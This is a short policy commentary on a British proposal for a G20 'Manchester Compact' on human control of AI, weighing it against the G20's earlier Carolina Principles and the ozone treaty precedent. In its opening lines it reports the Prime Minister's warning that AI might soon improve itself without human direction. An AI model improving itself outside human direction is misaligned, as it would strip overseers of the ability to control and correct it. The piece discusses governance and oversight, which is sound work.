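Britain will soon test how much governments are willing to agree to. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

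The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it, but it is also a difficult one. On 1 and 2 September, all its members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. Burnham would be asking the same governments for independent checks less than three months later. He has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so Britain may not have its own law in place when he asks.

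The announced outline does not include a cap on training. A compact on general principles would still be useful if it led to further commitments. The first treaty on the ozone layer, in 1985, required no cuts in CFCs, but countries agreed on cuts two years later. The most important part of the outline is "independent checks". If the United States and China let outsiders examine their developers' training records, inspectors could begin learning how to verify a limit before one exists. But if each country may choose its own checkers and keep the results secret, the compact will give no government a reason to trust that another has stopped.
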